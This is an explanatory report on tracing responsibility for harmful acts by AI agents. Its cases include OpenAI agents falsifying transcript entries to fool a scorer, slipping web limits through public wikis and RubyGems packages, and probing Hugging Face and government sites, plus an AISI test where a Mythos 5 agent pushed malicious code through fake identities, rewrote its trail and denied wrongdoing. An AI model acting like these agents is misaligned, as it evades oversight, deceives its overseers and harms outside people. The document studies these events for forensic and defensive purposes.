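In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the investigators found entries that the agents themselves had falsified. Every case they found was a small test, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts it gave to outsiders, unless its graders and monitors use a different record. OpenAI did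 not copy the message board until 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

### When the suspects write the record

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose a design that starts from this problem. They argue that after a group of AI agents commits a harmful act, "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent may write a misleading explanation of its actions, and whoever controls the logs may omit, reorder or invent entries. Ordinary tamper-proofing can show that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but not that the log is complete.

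Their remedy is independent witnessing. Small recording programs, which the agents cannot instruct or alter, sit at five points an agent must pass through to act: model calls, tool use, messages to other agents, memory writes and handovers of work. Each program numbers its entries, so a missing one leaves a gap. It also links each entry cryptographically to the one before and regularly publishes a short code that commits it to the log so far. An investigator can later check the log against those codes, without the company having to publish the log's contents.

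The design would have helped only partly here. OpenAI's agents communicated through a package store, which nobody had set up as a message channel, so a recorder on the official channel would have missed their messages. A recorder on tool use should still have caught the commands that wrote them. The paper acknowledges that a witness records only what passes through it, so a deployer has to know which channels it does not monitor.

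Sardianos and colleagues also limit what investigators may claim from each kind of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story pieced together from the logs | A hypothesis only |
| E1 | A sealed, complete record from one witness | A description of what happened |
| E2 | The same, plus replays showing what would have changed the outcome | A claim about cause |
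| E3 | The same, confirmed by witnesses in separately controlled systems | Naming the person or organisation responsible |

The comparison on 20 July partly resembled the top tier, since two companies with separate systems had recorded the same intruder. But neither company describes having the kind of sealed record the scheme requires, and without one, no finding can rise above the lowest tier, however careful the later work is. Under the scheme, the attribution to OpenAI would therefore be only a hypothesis, even though OpenAI has admitted it and the victim's records support it. The tiers don't take confessions into account, and they suit cases in which the operator denies everything or has something to gain from a false account.

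The paper's other main idea is attribution laundering, which means spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents until no single one is necessary for it. Suppose three agents hold the same stolen password and any one of them would have used it. Removing one agent would not have prevented the theft, so each can appear blameless, although removing all three would have prevented it.

Sardianos and colleagues measure this with a number they call the synergy residual. Investigators replay the events many times with some agents switched off and estimate how much that lowers the probability of the harm.

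synergy residual = (reduction with all agents off − sum of the reductions with each agent off alone) ÷ reduction with all agents off

With the shared password, switching off all three agents lowers the probability by 1 and switching off any one lowers it by 0, so the residual is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. A value near 1 means the group caused the harm and no single agent was decisive. If the theft instead needs three steps, each done by a different agent, switching off any one agent prevents it, so the residual is (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2.

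The Hugging Face attack probably combined the two patterns. One agent found the first usable credentials and the first way to make Hugging Face's server reveal data, and the attack might have stalled without it. After it shared them, agents in separate runs repeated the technique, and any one of those agents was replaceable. Nothing suggests that they spread the work to avoid blame. Calculating the residual would mean replaying the attack with the internal model, which OpenAI has shut down and encrypted. Nobody has tested the measure on such mixed cases either. According to the paper, a system that keeps spare agents for reliability would look much like laundering.

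OpenAI ran all 700 agents, so which of them was decisive matters little for liability. The question would be very important if several companies had run the agents and each could show that the attack would have succeeded without its own agents.

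## Agents traced from public records: the wikis and RubyGems

OpenAI's own run records established who had operated the agents at Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot see those records, but agents that write on other people's websites leave posts, names and network addresses. In September 2026 a small group of researchers used such traces to attribute two more incidents to OpenAI, one on disused wikis and the other at RubyGems, a registry where programmers share Ruby code.

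### The message board on DSEWiki

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the open web for other agents. According to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they did this partly by asking an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website a visitor can change without the usual posting tools. Its list included old wikis, and the search led to DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous ten years.

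*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEWiki. The agents were answering timed research questions, usually five in a row, and had as little as 65 seconds for the later ones. They were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. According to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, they used about 3,700 different names, all of which they made up.

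Many of those names referred to OpenAI. That alone proves little, because an impostor can type any name, and a customer's agent running on an OpenAI model might also describe itself that way. Network addresses are harder to fake. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, according to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), but Azure rents computers to anyone who pays, not just OpenAI.

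The best evidence came from visitors who didn't post. The wiki publicly logs its visitors' addresses, and addresses associated with OpenAI first appeared in the log on 21 June. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki. Someone trying to frame OpenAI could hardly have sent that traffic from the company's own network.

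The visits do not rule out that a customer ran the agents, though. OpenAI's staff might have looked at the wiki because a customer's agents were misbehaving, and they could have shut down a customer's account as easily as their own test. The quiz-like tasks suggest an internal test or training run, but customers run tests too. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that the agents were probably internal to OpenAI. They could not tell whether the tasks were for training or testing, and without access to the agents' written reasoning, they could only infer the agents' motives.

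OpenAI removed most of the doubt the following day, when it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The company also promised rules for reporting such events (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). As in the Hugging Face case, the admission is strong evidence.

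### Matching habits on other sites

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. He was sharing new sites within hours. A volunteer group he belongs to soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

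*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) reviews the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had matched strings of data from the German wiki with identical strings posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for agents working on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some traced the activity to Azure addresses. One investigator counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim.

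An identical long string is good evidence that two posts have a common source. A shared username or phrase is weaker evidence, especially when someone has searched the whole web for it, because a wide enough search will turn up some matches by chance. The match that led a searcher to a site can't be counted again as independent evidence about that site. Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

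Publishing the posts also made the agents easier to imitate. Since 4 September, anyone who wants to blame OpenAI has been able to copy the agents' names and phrases from a public download. Traces from the spring are much less likely to be imitations, provided the host site recorded their dates reliably.

### The flood at RubyGems

On 11 and 12 May, new accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems. The registry closed new sign-ups for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Maciej Mensfeld of its security team called the event a "major malicious attack", and RubyGems described the traffic as an attempt to overwhelm its service.

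Security companies named the RubyGems activity the GemStuffer campaign, a label for a set of related activity that does not identify anyone. The companies were puzzled by its purpose because the packages were collecting already public documents from UK local government websites. A news report at the time found the attackers' goals unclear for the same reason.

Someone with an ordinary internet connection has no need to attack a code registry to read a council's website, but an AI agent without permission to browse might. The choice of method was therefore a clue, though only to an investigator who had already considered a confined agent as a suspect. Wiedermann-Möller was the first to find that agents had probably uploaded the packages. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) made the case in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* on 11 September, four months after the flood.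 They worked from the packages, which are public, and also spoke to RubyGems and to RubyDoc.info, a documentation site that the agents had misused.

The dates they give for the packages matter when compared with those for the wikis:

| 2026 | RubyGems | Wikis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Earliest package attributed to the agents | |
| 8 May | First package with "oai" in its name | |
| 11–12 May | More than 2,000 packages | First observed attempt to edit a public wiki |
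| 24 May | | First successful post on DSEWiki |
| 26–27 May | 5 more packages | |
| 16 June | | Posts surge |
| 18 June | 83 more packages | |
| 22 June | | Posts stop abruptly |

### Testing the premises

Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which rated them 100% AI-generated. They treat this as evidence that agents were responsible, but not that the agents were OpenAI's. Even the first inference is fairly weak, because a human attacker can ask any company's chatbot to write malicious code.

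The names seem to point to OpenAI more directly. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one had a contact email address beginning "openaixyz". Coincidence is very unlikely, since a random string of 12 letters has about a 1 in 1,760 chance of containing "oai", and the email address includes the company's full name.

An impostor is more plausible, since anyone can choose a package name. But people who plant false evidence want it found, and these initials were in a public registry for four months before the researchers published their case. A customer's agent is harder to rule out, because an agent running on an OpenAI model might name its packages after OpenAI without intending to mislead.

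One agent left a comment in its code describing a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs". Southwark is a London borough, and "exfil" is short for exfiltration, the removal of data. The comment helps to explain what the package was for, and it fits an agent looking up council documents to answer a question. It does not identify an operator, because an impostor or a customer's agent could have written it.

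The remaining premise is that the packages and the wiki agents behaved alike. Both retrieved similar kinds of files using similar tricks, including the same outside service for fetching web pages. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this similarity the most convincing part of the case because OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

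He is right that the argument depends on this premise. Until 5 September, the behavioural match could show only that the same unknown operator was probably behind both incidents. To use invented numbers, if investigators were 90% sure that one operator ran both sets of agents and 80% sure that OpenAI ran the wiki agents, the match alone would make them 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% sure that OpenAI ran the RubyGems agents. Once OpenAI confirms that it ran the wiki agents, the 80% rises to nearly 100% and the 72% to about 90%. The 72% leaves out the chance that OpenAI ran the RubyGems agents while somebody else ran the wiki agents, which would raise it slightly. The confirmation rules out that case, so the 90% needs no such correction.

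The confirmation also gave investigators a verified sample of how OpenAI's internal agents name themselves. Before that, they could only guess that such agents would use the company's name. Iran's public claim of its 2022 strike in Iraq similarly gave investigators a verified sample of its drones.

The match in behaviour counts strongly against some of the alternatives. An impostor acting on 11 May could not have copied the agents' conduct on DSEWiki, because the agents first managed to post there on 24 May. A customer would have had to give its own agents the same kind of obscure questions, under similar restrictions on web access, during the same weeks.

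Another AI company is a more plausible alternative, because several companies train agents to look things up and anyone can use the page-fetching service. Its agents might behave similarly, but they would have little reason to call themselves "oai". The names are therefore the strongest evidence against this explanation, while the behaviour is the strongest evidence against an impostor or a customer. None of this evidence relies on model fingerprinting, which uses statistical patterns in a model's output.

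OpenAI's account to The Wall Street Journal agrees with the attribution. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company told the newspaper the agents were not supposed to have web access, so they turned RubyGems into a makeshift browser and used it to collect public data. That explains why the packages went after public documents. The account also treats the agents as OpenAI's own and describes the limits on them, which is close to an admission, although the company's words are summarized second-hand.

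Knowing who sent the packages does not establish how much harm they did. The agents tried at least six times to exploit a flaw that could have exposed other users' access keys. RubyGems, which had independently found and fixed the flaw in July, reviewed its records and found no evidence that anyone had used it. Kitts and colleagues could not entirely rule out that keys were stolen.

### What OpenAI knew

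The researchers report that OpenAI had not disclosed its responsibility to RubyGems before they published. Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems.

The public evidence that OpenAI knew about the activity is much stronger for the wikis. Visits from OpenAI's addresses in June show that somebody on its network had opened the pages, and the agents stopped a day after the first visit. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had learned of the incident weeks before it became public. It also cited four people who said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but that denial does not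 cover anyone outside the legal team.

OpenAI's report of 26 August on the Hugging Face attack did not explicitly mention the wikis. On 31 August the company answered a letter from Congress. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that one of the letter's questions clearly called for disclosure of the wiki incident. A later version of Satter and Seetharaman's story reported that the host of six affected wikis had received an unsigned email from OpenAI a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company.

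RubyGems has no comparable trail. The flood ended after the registry closed its sign-ups, so the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI intervened. Two days before the RubyGems report, OpenAI said that a broader review of agent activity had so far found nothing "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". OpenAI may already have found the RubyGems flood by then and judged it less serious. OpenAI's internal search records and messages from May onwards would show which of Willison's explanations is correct.

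### Earlier traces and government websites

On 23 September the nonprofit Transluce published a third set of public records. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found that agents had used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access. They dated this activity to at least 6 March, two months before the first RubyGems package, and possibly to November 2025. They also found attempts to hack three providers of public data:

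- the University of New Mexico's digital library, on 25 and 26 May
- Data USA, a site that charts US government statistics, on 28 May
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on 20 and 21 June

*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 24 September that Transluce attributed the Data USA and Australian attempts to OpenAI's agents but left the New Mexico case open, despite some similarities. The wiki independently supports the link to Data USA, since agents there had created pages with "DataUSA" in the title while working on questions about American wages and degrees.

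Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had disclosed a June break-in at the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government health data portal. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agents reached patient records, and that it had notified Australian officials after discovering the activity. Deutscher's article appears to treat the Medicare portal and the institute's website as one target, but they seem to be separate, so evidence of an attempt on one does not show that the other was broken into. By late September OpenAI said it had contacted dozens of affected organisations, including governments and universities.

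A follow-up on 30 September, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes failed attempts to hack a US Department of Education database and Library and Archives Canada, and aggressive probing of other government sites. It is more cautious about responsibility, and its summary attributes the activity to "rogue AI agents" without naming a company. The researchers found no case of the agents reaching non-public information.

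## Attackers who use AI agents and hide

OpenAI removed most of the doubt about its own agents by admitting that it had run them. A spy or thief who uses agents to attack a target will not admit it, so investigators have to rely on evidence the operator failed to hide. In the main cases that companies have published since late 2025, that evidence was either a model provider's own records or files the attackers had left exposed on a server. The companies that found the evidence sell AI models or security products, and they decided how much of it to publish.

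### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them and alerted affected organisations and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had breached a handful of them.

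The operators built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to many instances of Claude, so that no single request revealed the attack's purpose. They also claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

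### What the provider could see

Claude Code sends its requests to a hosted model, so Anthropic could examine the operators' instructions, the commands Claude issued and their results, along with the times and accounts involved. The company could identify the targets from these records and work out whether a person or the model was doing the work.

The speed of the requests was one clue. At the peak there were thousands, often several per second, which is faster than anyone can type. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary and corrected it the next day. An outsider might have found the original figure implausible but had no way to correct it.) Another clue was that far more data went into Claude than text came out. Anthropic took this to mean that Claude was sorting stolen material, not writing explanations for a person to read.

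Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. If the operators also used another model or typed commands by hand, those records are elsewhere. The company found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams, whose work it would have seen only if they also used Claude.

A session log in which an agent reports stealing a password does not prove that it stole one. Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes made things up, including passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. The victim's own logs can show whether a theft happened, so a provider has to check with the victim before it can say how much harm was done. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data in its investigation, and any summary that Claude wrote would need checking too.

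### From an account to a state

A careful attacker can fake, steal or rent an account's registration details, payment method and network addresses. The provider then looks for accounts that belong together because they share tools, instructions or targets. It groups these into a cluster and gives the cluster a label, such as GTG-1002. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 such labels under a single misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Each label reflects one company's judgement that certain activity has a common source, but doesn't identify who was responsible.

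Linking a cluster of accounts to a state takes further evidence, such as a server shared with a group that analysts already know, or intelligence passed on by a government. Anthropic did not publish its evidence of this kind. Its public summary gives "high confidence" in Chinese state sponsorship, while the full report states it as fact. The full report describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and lists the kinds of target. Those features would fit the intelligence service of any large state about equally well, so their likelihood ratio for China over another capable state is close to 1. The public evidence suggests that the attackers were organised and wanted intelligence, but the link to China depends on Anthropic's word.

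Outsiders cannot test that word. The report names no victims and includes no indicators, the network addresses and file signatures that other defenders could search for in their logs. TechRadar made the same complaint about Dream Security's August 2026 report on an AI-run campaign against Taiwan. That report had no indicators or confirmation from a victim, and it did not identify the model. In the summary, Dream Security claimed that the attackers had installed backdoors, although the report's account of the attack described them as blocked. Anthropic at least identified the model, and it told the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations what it knew. Some of them may have been able to check parts of the story, but Anthropic's report includes none of that checking.

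Holding details back can be reasonable, because naming a victim can hurt it and explaining how investigators linked the accounts would help other attackers avoid the same mistake. A compromise would be to let an independent team see the evidence and publish its own conclusion, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

Anthropic's interests affect some parts of its account more than others. Its admission that criminals or spies got past its safeguards is more believable because it is embarrassing. The company also argues that the abilities the attackers used make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", which is a sales argument as well as a safety one. Blaming a state makes the lapse look more excusable. None of this suggests that the attribution to a state is wrong, but it is the part of the report where the company had the most to gain and showed the least evidence. Even if the attribution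 is right, "state-sponsored" is too loose a term to settle whether China is legally responsible.

### Google and the Russian comments

A year later a different company, Google, found the attackers' software instead of their accounts. It published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) on 16 November, and Otto (2026) described the main case the same day in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The attack centred on a system that the researchers called "exploit_agent". When a software company releases a security fix, the system compares the old and new code, infers the flaw and attacks machines that have not yet installed the fix. According to Google, no person was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

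The attribution is based on Russian comments in the code, including an instruction to enter the access keys for AI models in the configuration file and not in a chat. Data on the attackers' staging server, where they kept files for the operation, suggested that the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state.

It was right to stop there. People speak Russian in many countries, and the fact that the victims were French does not identify the attackers. Russian comments are also easier to fake than they used to be, because someone who knows no Russian can have a model write fluent ones. The note about the keys is slightly better evidence than an ordinary comment, since it is useful only to the person running the system and an impostor would have less reason to think of it. One of the attackers' scripts deleted the hidden access points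 of rival hackers. A criminal who wanted sole control of the compromised machines might do this, but it is weak evidence of motive.

The keys could take investigators further than the comments, because the company that issued a key can look up the account behind it. But The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google had already found attackers stealing such keys and running AI on their victims' cloud accounts. A key may therefore lead to another victim. Google also suspects that one group linked to China ran an open-weight model on cloud systems it had broken into. No model provider would have a session log of that, and the victim would get the computing bill.

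Google has a wider range of sources than Anthropic had. Its May report (Google, 2026) listed them as its Gemini models, its research and its Mandiant unit, which investigates break-ins for clients. Google also had a commercial interest, since its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the November findings together with a defence product built on Gemini. The claim to a "first" needs the same caution, because Anthropic had already claimed the first large attack "without substantial human intervention", and TechRadar reported the August campaign against Taiwan as a world first. Each company defines a "first" differently, in a way that fits its own case.

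### Twelve agents and an undertaker

The case that came closest to identifying people by name began with *BOSSAI*, a report dated 4 November 2026 by the backup and security software company Acronis. It describes one operator in Taiwan who ran twelve AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The agents had separate jobs, such as maintaining servers, scanning for weaknesses and breaking in, although Lagonsin (2026) notes in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* that some were idle. There were far fewer victims than targets. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, and The Hacker News reports in *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) that the operator collected data in three countries.

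Acronis could examine the operator's whole working environment, which showed it more about the operator than a victim could learn. It found that commercial models had helped build the system but repeatedly refused to attack anything and requested proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and responded with lectures on computer crime law. The operator then turned to locally run models with their refusals removed, which made more mistakes. The operator had told the agents not to ask questions, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as out of scope.

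Those refusals matter for attribution because a provider whose model refused a string of hacking requests probably still has a record of them linked to an account. Acronis does not report asking any provider to check its records. It left open whether the operator belonged to an organisation, and presumed that the motive was financial.

Taiwanese police were already working on the case. 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意* (2026), a police account in Chinese, starts with an undertaker whom officers caught on 2 September on suspicion of telling bereaved families that the authorities had assigned him to their funerals, taking high fees and then not doing the work. To learn how he had heard of the deaths, investigators compared unusual connections to the fire service's systems with records of network use. This led them to three men with IT backgrounds, whose homes they searched between 10 and 13 November.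 A court detained two, and prosecutors released the third on bail.

*駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體* (張, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau alleges the three ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad from April and sold details of cardiac arrests to undertakers so the undertakers could reach the families first. The undertaker also allegedly bought a radio set to the fire service's channels, so some of his tips may not have involved AI. These were still allegations in mid-November.

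The police count three people, but Acronis counted one. Both may be right about what they saw, since three people can share one set of logins and look like a single user from inside the system, or one of them may have run the agents while the others found customers. Before agents, analysts could roughly estimate a team's size from how much it did and at what hours, but that method is almost useless when twelve agents work without a break.

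The shared name is weaker confirmation than it seems because the Bureau could have taken it from Acronis, which published "BOSSAI" twelve days before the Bureau's account appeared. 三立新聞網's *總是快一步！無照殯葬勾駭客集團* (2026) reports that the hackers called themselves "bossjy", which would be a stronger link if it came from the suspects' own devices. Checking the seized computers and phones for the agents' files should settle the question.

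The police got further than Acronis because they started from a customer. The agents could do the break-in, but somebody still had to sell the data to an undertaker, who then had to turn up in person.

### How far the evidence reached

In most of the other published cases, attribution stops earlier. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, found an open directory on the attackers' control server containing a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack, but attributed the campaign only to a Chinese-speaking group. In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), the security firm Hunt.io told two campaigns apart by their servers, tools and targets, though both used commercial AI models. The second campaign hit a district government in mainland China, so "Chinese-speaking" does not necessarily mean "working for China".

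For the August campaign against Taiwan, TechRadar points out that mainland Chinese usage is evidence of the operator's working language, while the traditional characters only reflect the victim's files. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* weighed whether the campaign was a state operation, the work of a contractor close to the state, or a false flag. It favoured a contractor or a patriotic hacker, considered a state operation almost as likely, and noted that no second firm had corroborated a link to any particular state body. In another case, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, placed a single operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai with moderate confidence after a misconfigured agent exposed the operator's files.

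| Case | Where the evidence lay | How far the public attribution went |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic's records | A state, with the grounds withheld |
| exploit_agent | Attackers' code and staging server | A language |
| BOSSAI | Operator's exposed system, then fire service logs | One person in Taiwan, then three suspects |
| Cisco Talos's case | Open directory on the control server | A language |
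| Unit 42's operator | Misconfigured agent | One person in one city |

The attributions to individuals depend on an exposed system or on police who can search a house, and outsiders cannot see the evidence for the one attribution to a state.

### What agents do to hacker profiling

AI agents leave a great deal of evidence behind. Claude kept running notes for the GTG-1002 operators on the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that another person could take over. Anyone who recovered those notes would have a record of the operation, though Claude sometimes made things up. Otto reports Google's view that automated tools of this kind give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, likewise found that agents used standard hacking tools but left "distinct operational traces" (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent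 Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*). Palo Alto Networks sells detection tools, so it has a reason to stress that attacks are detectable, and the page lists fifteen of its products and services above the findings. However, Google and Acronis saw much the same thing.

These traces are good evidence that an agent did the work, but much poorer evidence of whose agent it was. Analysts rely on personal habits to recognise a hacking group, but when a model chooses the tools and writes the commands, the traces reflect the model's habits, which are the same for all its customers. GTG-1002's tools were overwhelmingly open-source ones that any security tester might use. Google has also seen attackers adopt ready-made open-source attack frameworks, so even the software that directs the agents may be in common use.

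The parts of an attack that people still do remain personal. They write the instructions, set up the system, choose the targets and decide what to do with the data, and in the BOSSAI case they also had to find a buyer. Investigators can still learn something from the timing of those decisions, because people, unlike agents, sleep, but there are few decisions to time. Even if the attacks on all of GTG-1002's roughly thirty targets had gone through all four to six decisions, there would be only 120 to 180 moments when a person was certainly at the keyboard, and most of the attacks never got that far. Anthropic has the times of these decisions but has not published them.

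## Anonymous agents and proposals for agent identifiers

An operator does not need expertise in concealment to stay unidentified. In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The agent's operator later came forward and described how it worked, but nobody has publicly identified them.

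### The matplotlib attack post

The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and used the account crabby-rathbun on the code-sharing site GitHub. It proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib. PC Gamer reported that Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors. Willison (2026) noted the same week that the agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

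In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh collected the account's public activity to find out what had written the 1,100-word attack. The account had been active day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether a person ordered the attack, because an operator can message an agent at any point during a run.

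Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they wished. He suggested that they prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without revealing a name.

The operator came forward in mid-February with a statement on the agent's blog. Posting there shows that the writer had access to the blog, but not that the statement is true. According to the statement, the agent was a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator rarely sent it more than five to ten words. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. An investigator would have to identify the providers and request session logs from each.

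In a later post, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are careful guesses, based partly on writing style. The agent's posts have plain apostrophes and few errors, while the operator's statement has misspellings and the curly apostrophes that a word processor inserts. But the operator was anonymous, could have invented the whole account, and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The key denial in the statement is also garbled. Between two other denials, it reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", probably because the operator left out a "not".

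Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. In June 2026, AI Investigations, an open resource for people who examine AI incidents, listed the case as "attribution blocked" and called it the reference case for structurally impossible attribution. That description goes too far because, although the public cannot name the operator, GitHub presumably has the account's sign-up details and network addresses, and the model providers have payment records. A court order might obtain these records. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account so that a public record would survive.

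### An agent that edited its own trail

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, faced the reverse situation, in which the operator was known because it was AISI itself.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model makers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

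Most of the activity came from one Mythos 5 agent that tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent denied wrongdoing, replaced the malicious code with a new variant and described the change as fixing an accident. According to SC Media, the GitHub user who had flagged the code did not realise he was arguing with software, and he began to doubt his conclusion after replies from two accounts. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the code.

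An outside investigator would have seen what looked like several people, edited posts, and traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where a connection comes from. But AISI had the full run records and could match each action to a run and a model. The Tor traffic also exposed the agent by triggering AISI's security alert on 28 July. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour.

Accounts did not reliably show which agent had acted. One agent had several accounts, so anyone counting accounts would have taken it for several people. It also left public instructions for reusing them, which later agents found and followed, so several agents would have looked like one.

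After the editing, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations to ask whether an agent needs permission to change records that investigators may later rely on, and to keep copies that it cannot alter. Agents at OpenAI had already falsified entries in their own transcripts. The firm also notes that AISI had only the provider's summaries of the model's reasoning, which AISI cautioned may be less faithful than the original. This weakens any finding about what the agent believed, including whether it knew that the people it was deceiving were real.

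### What the operator's machine contains

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an assistant on the user's own computer. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) worked out what an examiner could recover from a computer running OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual computer, gave it a series of tasks, and copied the whole disk after each one. They then compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

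| Record | What it holds | Use in attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file and its backups | Model, permissions and connected chat services, now and earlier | What the agent could do at the time |
| Stored credentials | Keys for model providers and chat services | Which accounts to ask about |
| Persona and memory files | The agent's character, standing instructions and daily notes | What people had told it, and what it had written for itself |
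| Session records | Messages, tool calls with their results, and some reasoning | Who asked for what, and what the agent then did |
| Scheduled jobs and their history | Tasks that run without a new request | Which acts had no immediate human prompt |

The session records can identify the operator directly. When a user messages the agent through Telegram, the stored message includes the sender's display name, username, account number and the time. The information Shambaugh could see from outside was far less identifying.

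Some of this evidence disappears quickly. OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours the next time its logging program starts. Session records last longer, because deleting one only renames the file. If a tool call appears in the logs but not in the session record, someone may have tampered with the record. AI Investigations advises responders to revoke the agent's credentials first, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and to kill the process only as a last resort, because stopping an agent destroys evidence.

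To decide how far a person was responsible for an act, Gruber and Hilgert trace it back through the session record and place it in one of four classes:

- directly instructed by the user
- derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction
- initiated by the agent on its own
- indeterminate

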